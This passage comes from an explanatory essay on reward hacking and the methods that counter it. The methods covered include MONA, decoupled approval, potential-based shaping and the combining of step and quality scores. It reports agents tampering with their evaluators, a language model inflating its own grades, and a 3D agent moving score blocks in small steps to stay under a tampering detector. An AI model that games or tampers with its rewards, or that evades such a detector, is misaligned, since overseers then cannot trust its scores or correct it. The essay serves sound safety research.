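| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team | Plans that only the forecaster understands, possibly including exploits |
| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or for real, and uses the reward they earn | Exploits that the overseer completes without noticing |
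| Has the system finish the task in a simulator, and uses the result | Exploits that work in the simulator |
| Has the system finish the task in the real world, and uses the actual reward | Everything that ordinary training rewards |

The researchers expect the second construction to be right in many cases, and used it in the three experiments. It lets the overseer approve a good idea they could not have produced, since judging a plan is often easier than devising one. The overseer can also spend a long time on the forecast or ask the system to explain its plan, although a persuasive explanation gives the system another way to get undeserved approval.

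If an overseer relies on a prediction market, a better forecast can make the approval worse. In the loan task, traders might notice the cue about nationality and correctly predict that the summary will lead to a high reward. The overseer would see only the high prediction and approve the summary, rewarding an exploit without understanding it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when approval depends on an outcome. In the loan task, they gave each summary to a frozen model, which training no longer changed, and used the reward for that model's decision as the approval. Because the frozen model could not adapt to the summaries, the system could not coordinate with its own later decisions. The method is related to decoupled approval, which trains on ratings of actions other than the ones the system carries out.

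Multi-step hacking returned anyway. Suppose a neutral summary leads the frozen model to the rewarded decision 70% of the time, and a summary with a cue does so 85% of the time. The approvals are then 0.4 and 0.7, so even training with a one-step horizon favours the cue. The system did not need to coordinate with its future self, because it could influence the frozen model that finished the task.

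This result is also a reason against a common automatic method for labeling steps, which scores each step by how often attempts that continue from it succeed. These labels depend on the outcome even though each one applies to a single step.

The rule still lets the overseer look at an action's immediate effect. In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' post about MONA, co-author Rohin Shah recommends showing the overseer of a computer-using agent the screen that appears right after each action. This should prevent many simple mistakes, and Shah considers it safe.

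### Learned approval in Camera Dropbox

The approval in Camera Dropbox was calculated from how well each action served the intended solution. Real overseers have no such calculation, and developers would probably train a model to predict their approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) began to test this with two small classifiers. One predicted the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belonged to the exploit. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

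The table compares the best run using learned approval with results that Heath took from the files released with the original experiments.

| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 | 1,536 |

The absence of hacking in the last column is weak evidence of safety, because the agent mostly failed at the task. An agent that can hardly push a box into the hole is also unlikely to block the camera first. As Heath points out, the classifiers may have successfully constrained the agent or been too weak to teach it anything. Longer training might have produced the intended behaviour or the exploit.

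All of Heath's runs with learned approval used between 768 and 3,072 training steps, and most configurations had only one random seed. The experiments also left out approval based on completing the task, whether by the overseer or by the system in a simulator, so they don't test the prediction that safety falls as approval depends more on outcomes. The main evidence for that prediction is still the experiment with the frozen loan model.

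### Foresight or hindsight

MONA's rule against using outcomes conflicts with the hindsight method of Liang and colleagues, whose shopping advisers became more honest when the simulated buyer learned how the purchase turned out. Liang and colleagues worry that a system rated before the outcome is known will inflate the rater's expectations. Farquhar and colleagues, who proposed MONA, worry that rating after the outcome rewards exploits that work through it. They classify sycophancy as single-step hacking and prefer to reduce it by helping overseers judge better.

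The two groups' results are compatible because the outcomes they used differed in two ways. The shopping score measured what the buyer wanted, and the adviser could not change whether a television had 8K resolution. In the loan task, the score rewarded the use of nationality, which the researchers wanted to prevent, and the summary could influence the decision on which the score was based. Hindsight is therefore most promising when the outcome measures the right thing and the system can't manipulate it. If either condition fails, more accurate information about the outcome may strengthen the wrong behaviour.

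The shopping study was also a hard test of foresight, because the buyer knew only what the adviser had said. MONA allows a better-informed overseer, and one who could see the product table would mark down a false claim without waiting for a purchase.

That solution is less useful when nobody knows the relevant facts in advance, as with career advice or a new medical treatment. An early rating may then be little more than a guess, while a late one may reward an exploit. Neither group tested a task that offered both false promises and multi-step exploits, so their experiments don't show which danger would be greater.

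### The cost in performance

MONA gives up some reward by design. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved the move in advance, so training with MONA would have been unlikely to produce it.

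A system with a short horizon can still outperform its overseer. Suppose the approval for an action equals the reward an expert would earn by taking over immediately afterwards. If the expert's usual action leads to a total of 5 and another action leads to 6, MONA chooses the other action, and it can make a similar improvement at the next step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting policy earns at least as much as the expert. They also prove that MONA is optimal if the approval comes from an optimal policy. Both proofs assume exact approval and perfect optimisation.

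Occasional errors by the overseer don't necessarily ruin performance either. Shah gives the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu instead of the booking page, but would then approve going back. The agent would be inefficient but could still make the booking.

Shah defends training a system with MONA, rather than having an AI overseer choose the actions itself, on the grounds that real performance rose during training in both language-model experiments, so the trained system became better than the model it started from. The coding result is weaker evidence for this, because the researchers had told the system to program badly but had not handicapped the model that rated its tests.

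In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking. Newer evidence suggests that long tasks make this harder. *SpecBench* (2026) measures a "reward hacking gap" in coding agents. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on those with over 25,000 lines. More capable models had smaller gaps, but the gaps did not disappear.

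These figures give more reason to look for multi-step exploits in long tasks. They don't show that a shorter training horizon would remove those exploits, because the benchmark varies task length and not how far back training carries the reward.

### Whether the danger moves into the approver

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that short-horizon training mostly moves the danger into the overseer's judgment. To teach a long task, the overseer has to forecast what the system will do later, and making that forecast may expose the overseer to the same manipulation as seeing the real outcome.

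Ngo imagines a system that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to spread propaganda through the book. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer forecasts how the novel will continue. If the forecast is detailed enough to include the propaganda, the propaganda may persuade the overseer, who then rates the paragraph higher. Ngo argues that a forecast too vague to include the propaganda will probably also be too vague to guide a difficult project such as building a rocket.

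Ngo also points out that a developer can convert any approval score into a reward for ordinary training:

reward = approval now − γ × highest approval available at the next step

In the checklist example, "approval" means everything MONA rewards at a step. With γ = 1, subtracting the later reward from the approval gives 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 for the thorough checklist and 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3 for the easy one. Ordinary training then adds the later rewards back, which returns the totals to 0.9 and 0.7. It makes the same choice as MONA, so the short horizon isn't essential to the result.

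The conversion works because it subtracts the later reward that made the easy checklist attractive. The rewards developers normally write don't include this subtraction. A developer who already has the approval scores gains little from converting them, since the algorithm must then work out again which step deserves the credit.

Defenders of short-horizon training also argue that errors in approval are less dangerous than errors in ordinary rewards. Under ordinary training, a system can learn to take many steps towards one overvalued outcome, whereas under MONA each of those steps also has to look good to the overseer. An exploit that the overseer can't foresee earns no extra approval, so the overseer doesn't need to detect it. This argument is strongest when the overseer's errors at different steps are unrelated, and weaker in Ngo's example, where the same propaganda raises the rating of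 every paragraph.

Farquhar and colleagues accept a related concern, which they credit largely to Ngo, that training each step on its own reward doesn't guarantee that the system will think only one step ahead. Predicting what an overseer will approve may require long-term planning. The system may also acquire goals that its training did not reward, and choose an action now that commits it to pursuing them later. Or each step towards a harmful result may look best to the overseer. MONA removes one incentive for multi-step hacking, but it can't rule it out.

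### How outer training loops restore long-run incentives

A developer can also bring back long-run incentives by accident. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
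|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step but lowers the next reward by 1, so an agent that always defects averages −0.5 and one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so the agent should have ignored the next step and defected. Cooperation would show that the long-run incentive had somehow influenced the agent.

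Agents trained with a simple algorithm almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Cooperation then often became common, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each agent still learned only from its immediate reward, but agents that happened to cooperate had better results and so were more likely to be copied.

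Long-run behaviour could also appear without this outer loop. In three of five runs of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the average reward for each action, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its previous action, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating, when the reward was 0, and mostly defected after defecting, when the reward was −0.5. Its estimated reward for cooperating was therefore about as high as for defecting, even though cooperating always lowered the immediate reward.

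Krueger and colleagues propose moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that a different agent benefits from each act of cooperation. In most cases, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, but cooperation still reached 20% with ten agents and replacement after every step. The remedy did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training made recommendations more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further.

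These environments are far simpler than language-model training, and the strongest effects needed large populations. But a developer who trains several systems with MONA and keeps the one that completes the most tasks is also selecting for outcomes. If one system happens to have learned a multi-step exploit, this selection may favour it. Choosing between the systems by the overseer's ratings of individual steps would avoid this, but it would make it harder to tell which system is best at finishing the task.

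## When the system's own actions can alter the rating

Even with a horizon of one step, training favours any action that raises the present score, including one that changes the score after the rater has given it. Suppose the health assistant can run commands on the computer that records its ratings. A rater gives a reply 3 out of 10, but the assistant has edited the scoring script to add 5, so the score used in training is 8. The rater judged the reply correctly and has not changed their mind, unlike Bob, whose preferences the system altered.

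Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues formalized this problem mathematically in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Their model also covers accidents, such as a faulty sensor that reports a high reward in a bad situation. They found that traditional reinforcement learning does poorly when rewards are corrupted, even under strong simplifying assumptions.

Language-model agents do try to change their scores when they can. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) describes tests of two agents on three machine-learning engineering tasks. The agents tried to tamper with the evaluation program in half the episodes. When the researchers locked the program, the gap between reported and true scores fell to about zero.

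Blocking a system's access to the process that rates it is the obvious remedy where it works. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which deliberately lets a model overwrite its own evaluator during training, acknowledges that restricting the model's permissions is generally simpler than the remedy it studies. But a developer may not be able to secure everything that a very capable system could reach. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) therefore looked for a training method that gives a system no incentive to tamper even when it can.

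### True approval and the score that arrives

Let δ(s, k) be the rater's true approval of action k in state s. As in MONA, approval includes a forecast and the horizon is one step. The system carries out an action a, which leads to a new state s′, and training receives

observed score = δ(s, k) + c(s′)

The second term, the corruption, depends on the state the system has reached but not on the action the rater was judging, as if the system had pressed a button that adds 10 to every score. Uesato and colleagues need some restriction like this because Everitt's group had proved that learning is impossible if corruption can take any form. For example, if the score were always 10, the system would learn nothing about what the rater thought.

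In ordinary approval training, the rater evaluates the action the system carried out, so k and a are the same. The table applies the researchers' two-action example to the health assistant.

| Action carried out and rated | True approval | Corruption | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the user | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Edit the scoring script | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Training makes editing the script more common, although the rater correctly preferred the answer. This can happen even when most attempts at tampering fail. An attempt with a 20% chance of adding 10 points gains 2 points on average, more than the 1 point of approval the assistant loses by making it.

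This is a signal fault, because the rater made no mistake. A rater could counteract it by giving the edit −20, but would have to recognise the edit as tampering and know roughly how many points it adds, not just judge correctly which action is better.

### Rating one action and carrying out another

One solution is to collect the rating before the assistant acts. The assistant describes what it proposes to do, and the rater scores the proposal. An edit to the scoring script can't raise its own score, because the rater has already submitted that score. However, a rater has to be available before every action.

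Decoupled approval achieves a similar effect without the wait. The policy samples two actions independently from the same probabilities. The system carries out the first and asks the rater to score the second. Training uses that score only to adjust the probability of the second action. The rater can give the score later.

If the assistant is equally likely to choose either action, four combinations are equally common:

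| Action carried out | Action rated | True approval | Corruption | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer | Edit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit | Answer | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Edit | Edit | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The observed score averages 6 when the rater judges the answer and 5 when the rater judges the edit. The edit still inflates scores, but it adds the same 5 points to both averages. The difference of 1 point matches the rater's true opinion, so training favours the answer.

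### Why the corruption cancels

The proof concerns policy gradients, a family of algorithms that adjust the policy's parameters directly. Let π(k) be the probability that the policy chooses action k in the present state, and let g(k) be the gradient of log π(k), the direction of change that makes k more probable. Each update multiplies the observed score by g(k), so the average update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) · g(k)]

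Multiplying out the bracket separates the approval from the corruption:

E[δ(s, k) · g(k)] + E[c(s′) · g(k)]

The corruption depends on the action carried out, while g(k) depends on the action rated. The policy chose these independently, and the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. The second term therefore becomes

E[c(s′)] · E[g(k)]

The last factor is zero. Since g(k) equals ∇π(k)/π(k), weighting it by π(k) and adding over all actions gives

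E[g(k)] = Σ π(k) · ∇π(k)/π(k) = ∇ Σ π(k) = ∇1 = 0

In words, probabilities always add up to 1, so any increase in one must come out of the others. Only the first term remains:

E[δ(s, k) · g(k)]

This is the average update that uncorrupted ratings would have produced. The step that relies on independence fails for ordinary approval training, because the action being rated also caused the corruption.

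The result holds in the two-action example. Suppose the policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of answering. When both actions have a probability of 0.5, g is 0.5 for the answer and −0.5 for the edit. The four combinations in the table produce updates of 0.5, 0, 5.5 and −5, which average 0.25, the same as with uncorrupted ratings. Ordinary approval training on corrupted scores gives an average update of −2.25, which moves the policy towards editing.

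The updates are correct only on average. An update of −5 pushes the policy away from answering in one case, and an update of 5.5 pushes it back too far in another, so large corruptions make training noisier. The method also doesn't penalise tampering itself. Training follows the rater's opinion, so if the rater thought the edit was as good as the answer, training would favour neither.

### A score made of two blocks

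To test the method, the researchers needed an environment where an agent could change its own score. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world that stores the score as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw like any other object. Moving one block changes the next score, and moving the other changes every later score in the episode.

In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a door with a large apple behind it. Collecting the large apple earns 10 points and ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the score on the blocks ever differed from the true score by more than 10.

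The approval came from a trained agent, not a person. The researchers trained this agent on the true rewards, which it received directly and not through the blocks. They then used its estimates of each action's value as the approval for other agents. These estimates included no penalty for tampering.

The table shows results averaged over two training runs, with 5,000 test episodes. The return is the true number of points per episode.

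| Training | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning, rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Comparison agent, true rewards received directly | 6% | 14.8 |

The comparison agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is presumably the rate at which an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the same level.

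The largest improvement, from 78% to 18%, came before decoupling. The two agents with those results differed in their feedback, horizon and learning algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed. In videos, the approval-trained agents mostly gathered apples and tampered only when their route happened to pass the blocks, which suggests that the short horizon mattered.

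The fall from 18% to 6% is better evidence for decoupling, because only the choice of rated action changed. Tampering rates varied by less than 3% between runs, except under standard reinforcement learning, where they varied by 20% across three runs. The difference between returns of 13.4 and 13.7 is too small to count as a gain.

The researchers also tried punishing tampering. They trained a neural network to detect it, subtracted a penalty from the reward and ended the episode when the detector put the probability of tampering above 50%. The detector had caught every tampering episode by a separate agent that was not trained against it. But an agent trained with the penalty learned to alternate between the blocks, moving each a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of all episodes it did so without setting off the detector.

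In a second 3D task, the simulated rater had learned to disapprove of tampering. Agents trained on its approval tampered in only 1–3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. Decoupling therefore matters most when the rater doesn't already steer the system away from opportunities to tamper.

Neither 3D task fully satisfies the assumption behind the proof, because pushes and throws may not affect all ratings equally. The researchers tested the method in 1,000 small, randomly generated decision problems that satisfy the assumption exactly. Decoupled policy gradients achieved more than 80% of the simulated rater's return in every problem, while ordinary approval training did so in 35% of them.

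### Why Q-learning needs a correction

Independent sampling alone doesn't protect every algorithm. In Q-learning, which usually picks the action with the highest estimated score, changes in the policy during training can link the two sampled actions over time, even though they are independent at each step.

Suppose the health assistant's training has two phases of equal length, and it edits the script 90% of the time in the first and 10% of the time in the second. The expected corruption is 9 in the first phase and 1 in the second.

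| | Mostly editing | Mostly answering | Average over all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed score for the answer | 10 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Observed score for the edit | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |

The answer scores 1 point higher than the edit in each phase. But the edit looks much better overall because most of its ratings come from the phase with inflated scores, while most of the answer's ratings come from the other phase.

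Importance sampling corrects this by weighting each rating in inverse proportion to the probability of asking for it. Both phases then count equally, and the averages become 6 for the answer and 5 for the edit. Policy gradients don't need a separate correction, because g(k) already divides by π(k).

In the researchers' two-action problem, decoupled Q-learning with the correction favoured the right action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs. Without the correction it did so in 15 runs, and ordinary approval Q-learning never did. The pattern was similar in the main 3D task:

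| Q-learning method | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval with the correction | 12% | 11.9 |

All three methods used the same simulated rater, so removing the correction raised tampering from 12% to 19% without any change in how the rater judged. The corrected version still tampered more often than the comparison agent. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the correction may work less well when a neural network estimates the scores, because they proved their result for the case where each action in each state has its own estimate.

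### When decoupling is not enough

The proof fails if the corruption depends on which action the rater is judging. Suppose that, with probability p, the assistant edits the script to add 10 points only to ratings of script-editing. The observed score for the answer is always 1, while the score for the edit averages 10p, so decoupled training favours the edit whenever p is above 10%.

Decoupling still helps when p is small. At 5%, the edit's average rating is only 0.5, and training makes the edit rarer. Ordinary approval training would give it a 10 every time the assistant tried it. Uesato and colleagues suspect that this explains why the method worked in the 3D world, where the assumption doesn't strictly hold, but they leave a proof to later work.

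The form of the feedback also matters. In additional tests, agents imitated a demonstrator whose recommended action appeared on the blocks as a number. Adding to that number changes which action is recommended, whereas adding the same amount to every rating preserves their order. Returns fell by roughly half with one imitation method and by three-quarters with another.

Decoupled approval also makes the rater's job harder, because the rater has to predict what an action would lead to without seeing it carried out. The theory assumes that these predictions are accurate. The simulated rater had learned from true rewards, an advantage that people don't have. Each approval-trained agent took roughly 100 million steps in the simulated world, far too many for people to rate. The researchers hope to reduce this number and cite earlier approval-based systems that learned simple games from less than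 15 minutes of human feedback.

An action that does harm in a single step remains dangerous under decoupled approval. The rater may approve it because the harm is not apparent, and decoupling leaves that approval unchanged. The system may also take a harmful action while the rater is judging a different one. Asking for approval first would let the rater veto the action, but decoupled approval omits this safeguard so that the system does not have to wait.

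### Tests on language models since 2020

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model by carrying out one sampled action and rating another. Hacking returned in a related test, the frozen-model test in the loan task, but approval in that test was based on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues say decoupled approval rests on stronger assumptions than MONA does.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) comes closest to testing a corrupted score. Africa and Ting trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to complete a task and then grade their own work. In one version, the model's grade became its reward, while in another the model still graded itself but the reward came from an external measure of accuracy.

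When Llama-3.1-8B's own grades became its reward, it soon gave its summaries nearly full marks, while their measured accuracy stayed at about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that didn't grade itself reached an accuracy of about 0.20. Self-grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. Part of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and the rest came from letting the model set its own reward.

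This supports the general point that a system shouldn't control its training score. But Africa and Ting replaced the corrupted score with a secure one, so they didn't test decoupled approval, which is for cases where no secure score is available.

A language model can also influence its training data without changing any score. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model to write better answers when it mentioned "AI" and worse ones when it didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers had similar content, it ranked the one without "AI" higher 79.4% of the time. Yet after RLHF on its rankings, the share of answers containing the word rose from 19.4% to nearly 100%.

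The rater correctly chose the better answers, but a comparison doesn't record the reason for the choice. This is another signal fault, and decoupling would not remove it, because both sampled answers would come from the same policy and the rated one would show the same link between quality and the unwanted word. When Hahm and colleagues made answers with and without the word similar in quality, choosing the highest-scoring answers no longer made the word more common. They built the link into the model on purpose, and it is not yet known whether ordinary training produces such links strongly enough to matter.

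## Combining scores across steps and qualities

A task with several steps produces several scores, and so does an answer that a rater judges for helpfulness, safety and style. To train on these scores, developers have to combine them into a single number, usually by adding them up. The total can be misleading even when every score is accurate.

Adding up approval across steps is especially risky because approval, as in MONA, already includes a forecast of what a step will lead to. Suppose an assistant has to book a doctor's appointment, and an overseer gives each step a score of 1 if it will lead to a booking. An assistant that books in two steps gets 2, and one that takes five steps gets 5. The overseer judged every step correctly, but the total counts the same appointment once per step, which rewards taking longer. MONA avoids this because it never adds one step's approval to another's.

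### Why an agent may circle instead of arriving

Suppose an agent is three moves from a goal, and the task ends when it gets there. A rater gives 1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for each move away. Going straight to the goal earns 3 in total, while stepping forward and back earns 1 every two moves, or 50 over 100 moves. An agent that maximises its total therefore never reaches the goal.

Discounting helps only if it is heavy. With γ = 0.9, the direct route is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, or 2.71, while circling forever is worth 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or about 5.26. With γ = 0.5, the direct route is worth 1.75 and circling about 1.33. In this example, turning back just before the goal gives a higher return than reaching it whenever γ is above about 0.62.

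In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone identified this "positive circuits" problem in agents that learn from rewards given by a human trainer. They traced it to people's tendency to give positive rewards, and found that tasks with a goal needed heavy discounting of future rewards. In *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* (2015), they changed simple tasks so that they continued after the agent reached the goal. This reduced the problem and sometimes removed it. But when the learning algorithm updated mainly the states near the agent, generous rewards caused trouble even in continuing tasks.

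The loop results from both the trainers' generosity and the adding up of rewards across steps. It would not form if training counted only the immediate reward, or if trainers penalised each retreat as much as they praised each advance.

### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to reward progress without creating loops. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising it is, and adds a bonus to the ordinary reward for moving from s to s′:

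F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A potential-based shaping bonus provably never changes which policies are optimal, whatever potentials the designer chooses. Any bonus of another form provably changes the optimal policy in some environment.

In the example, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, with γ = 1. Moving from distance 3 to distance 2 earns −2 − (−3), or 1. Moving back earns −3 − (−2), or −1, so the loop earns nothing. The same is true of longer loops, because the agent gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it on departure:

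(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + (Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₂)) = 0

When γ is below 1, the discounted bonuses along any route to the goal add up to −Φ(s₀), provided the goal has a potential of 0. Every route in the example therefore earns the same total bonus of 3, so only the ordinary reward affects which route is best.

The original scale of 1 and 0 failed because it rewarded each move towards the goal without penalizing moves away from it. If the rater was asked only whether a move went towards the goal, every rating was correct, and the loop came from a fault in how the signal was built.

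### Mistaking advantage for reward

Loops can also arise when a developer fits a reward model to comparisons. Researchers often show raters two short clips of an agent's behaviour and assume that the raters prefer the one with more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that raters are more likely to judge the quality of the agent's decisions.

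Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for every move until it reaches its goal. A clip of two moves towards the goal and a clip of two moves away both have a total reward of −2, but most people would prefer the first. The clips differ in optimal advantage, which compares an action with the best one available rather than the average. A move towards the goal has an optimal advantage of 0, while a move away has −2 because the agent wastes that move and needs another to undo it.

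A model fitted to such preferences learns advantages, which the usual method then adds up as though they were rewards. This would do no harm if the advantages were exact, because the best action in each state would score 0 and every other action would score less, so no loop could earn a positive total. An exact advantage is the ordinary reward plus a bonus of the kind the shaping theorem covers, with each state's potential set to the best total the agent can still earn from there.

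But comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the zero point. If every learned score were 1.5 too high, a step back would score −0.5 and a step forward 1.5, so the agent would gain 1 each time it stepped forward and back, and would never finish the task. If the scores were too low, the agent would try to end it as soon as possible.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on small grids with simulated preferences. They compared an agent that chose the action with the highest learned score with one that added the scores up as rewards. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, they had correctly predicted the better method from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total. The simulated rater judged by advantage, as the theory assumes, so the loops came from how training used the scores.

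One remedy is to let the clips run past the end of the task, where every further step earns 0. This moves the scores closer to the right zero point. Another is not to add the scores. Knox and colleagues point out that RLHF for chatbots already handles separate replies this way. If a developer began adding reply scores over a whole conversation, an assistant might get a higher total by prolonging the conversation or cutting it short.

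### Sum, mean or minimum of step scores

Process supervision raises the same question for reasoning. Suppose a process reward model scores the steps of two solutions, and the second contains one serious mistake.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and sound | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| Long, with a mistake | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.2, 0.95, 0.95 | 4.95 | 0.83 | 0.2 |

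The sum gives the flawed solution a higher score mainly because that solution is longer. The mean removes the advantage of length but lets five good steps make up for a bad one. Only the minimum gives the sound solution a higher score. Taking the minimum suits mathematics because one wrong step can invalidate everything after it.

Taking the minimum score treats a solution with three serious mistakes like a solution with one, and a single wrongly low score can give a good solution a low overall score.

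Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, noticed that researchers often use the minimum score to choose between finished solutions but add the scores up in training. They instead weighted each score r in proportion to e^(−r/T) before adding, so that low scores count most. With T = 0.1, the value they used, the weighted scores of the flawed solution above add up to 0.20, almost exactly its minimum score.

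This also changes how much credit each step receives. If training adds the scores, the mistaken fourth step gets 2.1, which is its own score plus those of the two good steps after it. If training takes the minimum, the first four steps each get 0.2 and the last two get 0. Training then compares these figures with those of other solutions to the same problem.

Cheng and colleagues fitted a process reward model to the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues' project and used it to train several Qwen models. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on five benchmarks:

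| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.5% |
| Sum of step scores, after 80 training steps | About 30% |
| Check of the final answer | 48.3% |
| Minimum of step scores | 49.3% |
| Minimum of step scores, plus answer checks on a tenth of problems | 53.3% |

Training on the sum of the step scores collapsed after 25 training steps. Steps in which the model thought about the problem scored higher than steps in which it tried to solve it, so the model learned to think without producing a solution. Training on the minimum step score remained stable for much longer and needed only about 30% as many training steps as answer-checking to reach the same accuracy. Both methods used step scores from the same reward model, so the early collapse came from adding the scores.

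Using the minimum did not fully prevent reward hacking. After 270 training steps, the model trained only on step scores began to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", or empty ones. The process reward model gave these high scores because it scored each step without information about whether a solution would follow. A judge shown where the reply ended could have scored it lower, so the fault lay partly with the judge and partly with how the signal was built. Checking a tenth of the answers was enough to control the problem.

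The number of steps can also affect how a solution compares with others. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average score per step, solutions with more steps lost more, and the model learned to write everything as one very long step.

### Weighted sums of qualities

Adding scores causes a similar problem when a rater scores several qualities of one answer. Suppose a developer gives helpfulness a weight of 0.5, safety 0.3 and style 0.2, and a rater gives two answers about ibuprofen accurate scores out of 10 for each quality.

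| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Style | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, but misses a drug interaction | 9 | 2 | 9 | 6.9 |
| Plainer, but mentions the interaction | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.8 |

The detailed answer wins because its helpfulness and style make up for its poor safety. Changing the weights to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 would put the plainer answer ahead, by 6.8 to 4.8. But a polite refusal that scores 1 for helpfulness, 10 for safety and 7 for style would then beat both, with 7.6. Weights determine how much a high score for one quality makes up for a low score for another, but the developer may want a minimum standard for each.

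In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues use the term "compression" for cases where very different answers receive the same score and training pushes the policy towards whichever is easiest to produce. Adding a new score can also weaken the influence of the existing ones, which was part of OpenAI's explanation for its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025.

### Making a sum mean "all of these"

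Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose transforming each score before adding. For each quality, the developer chooses a reference answer that is good enough. If r is the reward model's score for a new answer and r_ref its score for the reference, the transformed score is

u = log [1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))]

The expression in brackets is the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater prefers the new answer to the reference. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the sum of the transformed scores is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good enough in every respect. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compare two answers:

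| | Balanced answer | Unbalanced answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of beating the reference on helpfulness | 90% | 45% |
| Chance of beating the reference on harmlessness | 90% | 99% |
| Sum of ordinary scores, relative to the references | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Product of the two chances | 0.81 | 0.45 |

The answers have the same ordinary sum, but the transformed sum favours the balanced one by a factor of about 1.8. The transformation also reduces the reward for improving what is already good. With a penalty weight β of 1, raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes that answer about ten times as likely under ordinary scores, but only 1.01 times as likely under transformed ones.

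The multiplication assumes that, for a given answer, the judgement of one quality is independent of the judgement of another. The developer still has to set priorities, now by choosing the references. A low reference for helpfulness is easy to beat, so training soon shifts to improving harmlessness.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on helpfulness and harmlessness. They counted an answer as a success only if it beat the starting model's median answer on both. Transformed scores produced more successes than the best ordinary weighted sum they found. The advantage also appeared when they picked the best of several answers from the starting model, and when training changed the model only a little. Reward hacking is limited in these cases, so they attribute the gain mainly to the better way of combining scores. But this measure of success matched the method's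 goal, and a developer who would accept a little less safety for much more help might prefer the ordinary sum.

### Rubrics and what they leave out

A rubric breaks an answer's quality into a longer list. For each question it names criteria, such as "mentions kidney disease", and gives each a weight. A judge, usually a language model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual formula:

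reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

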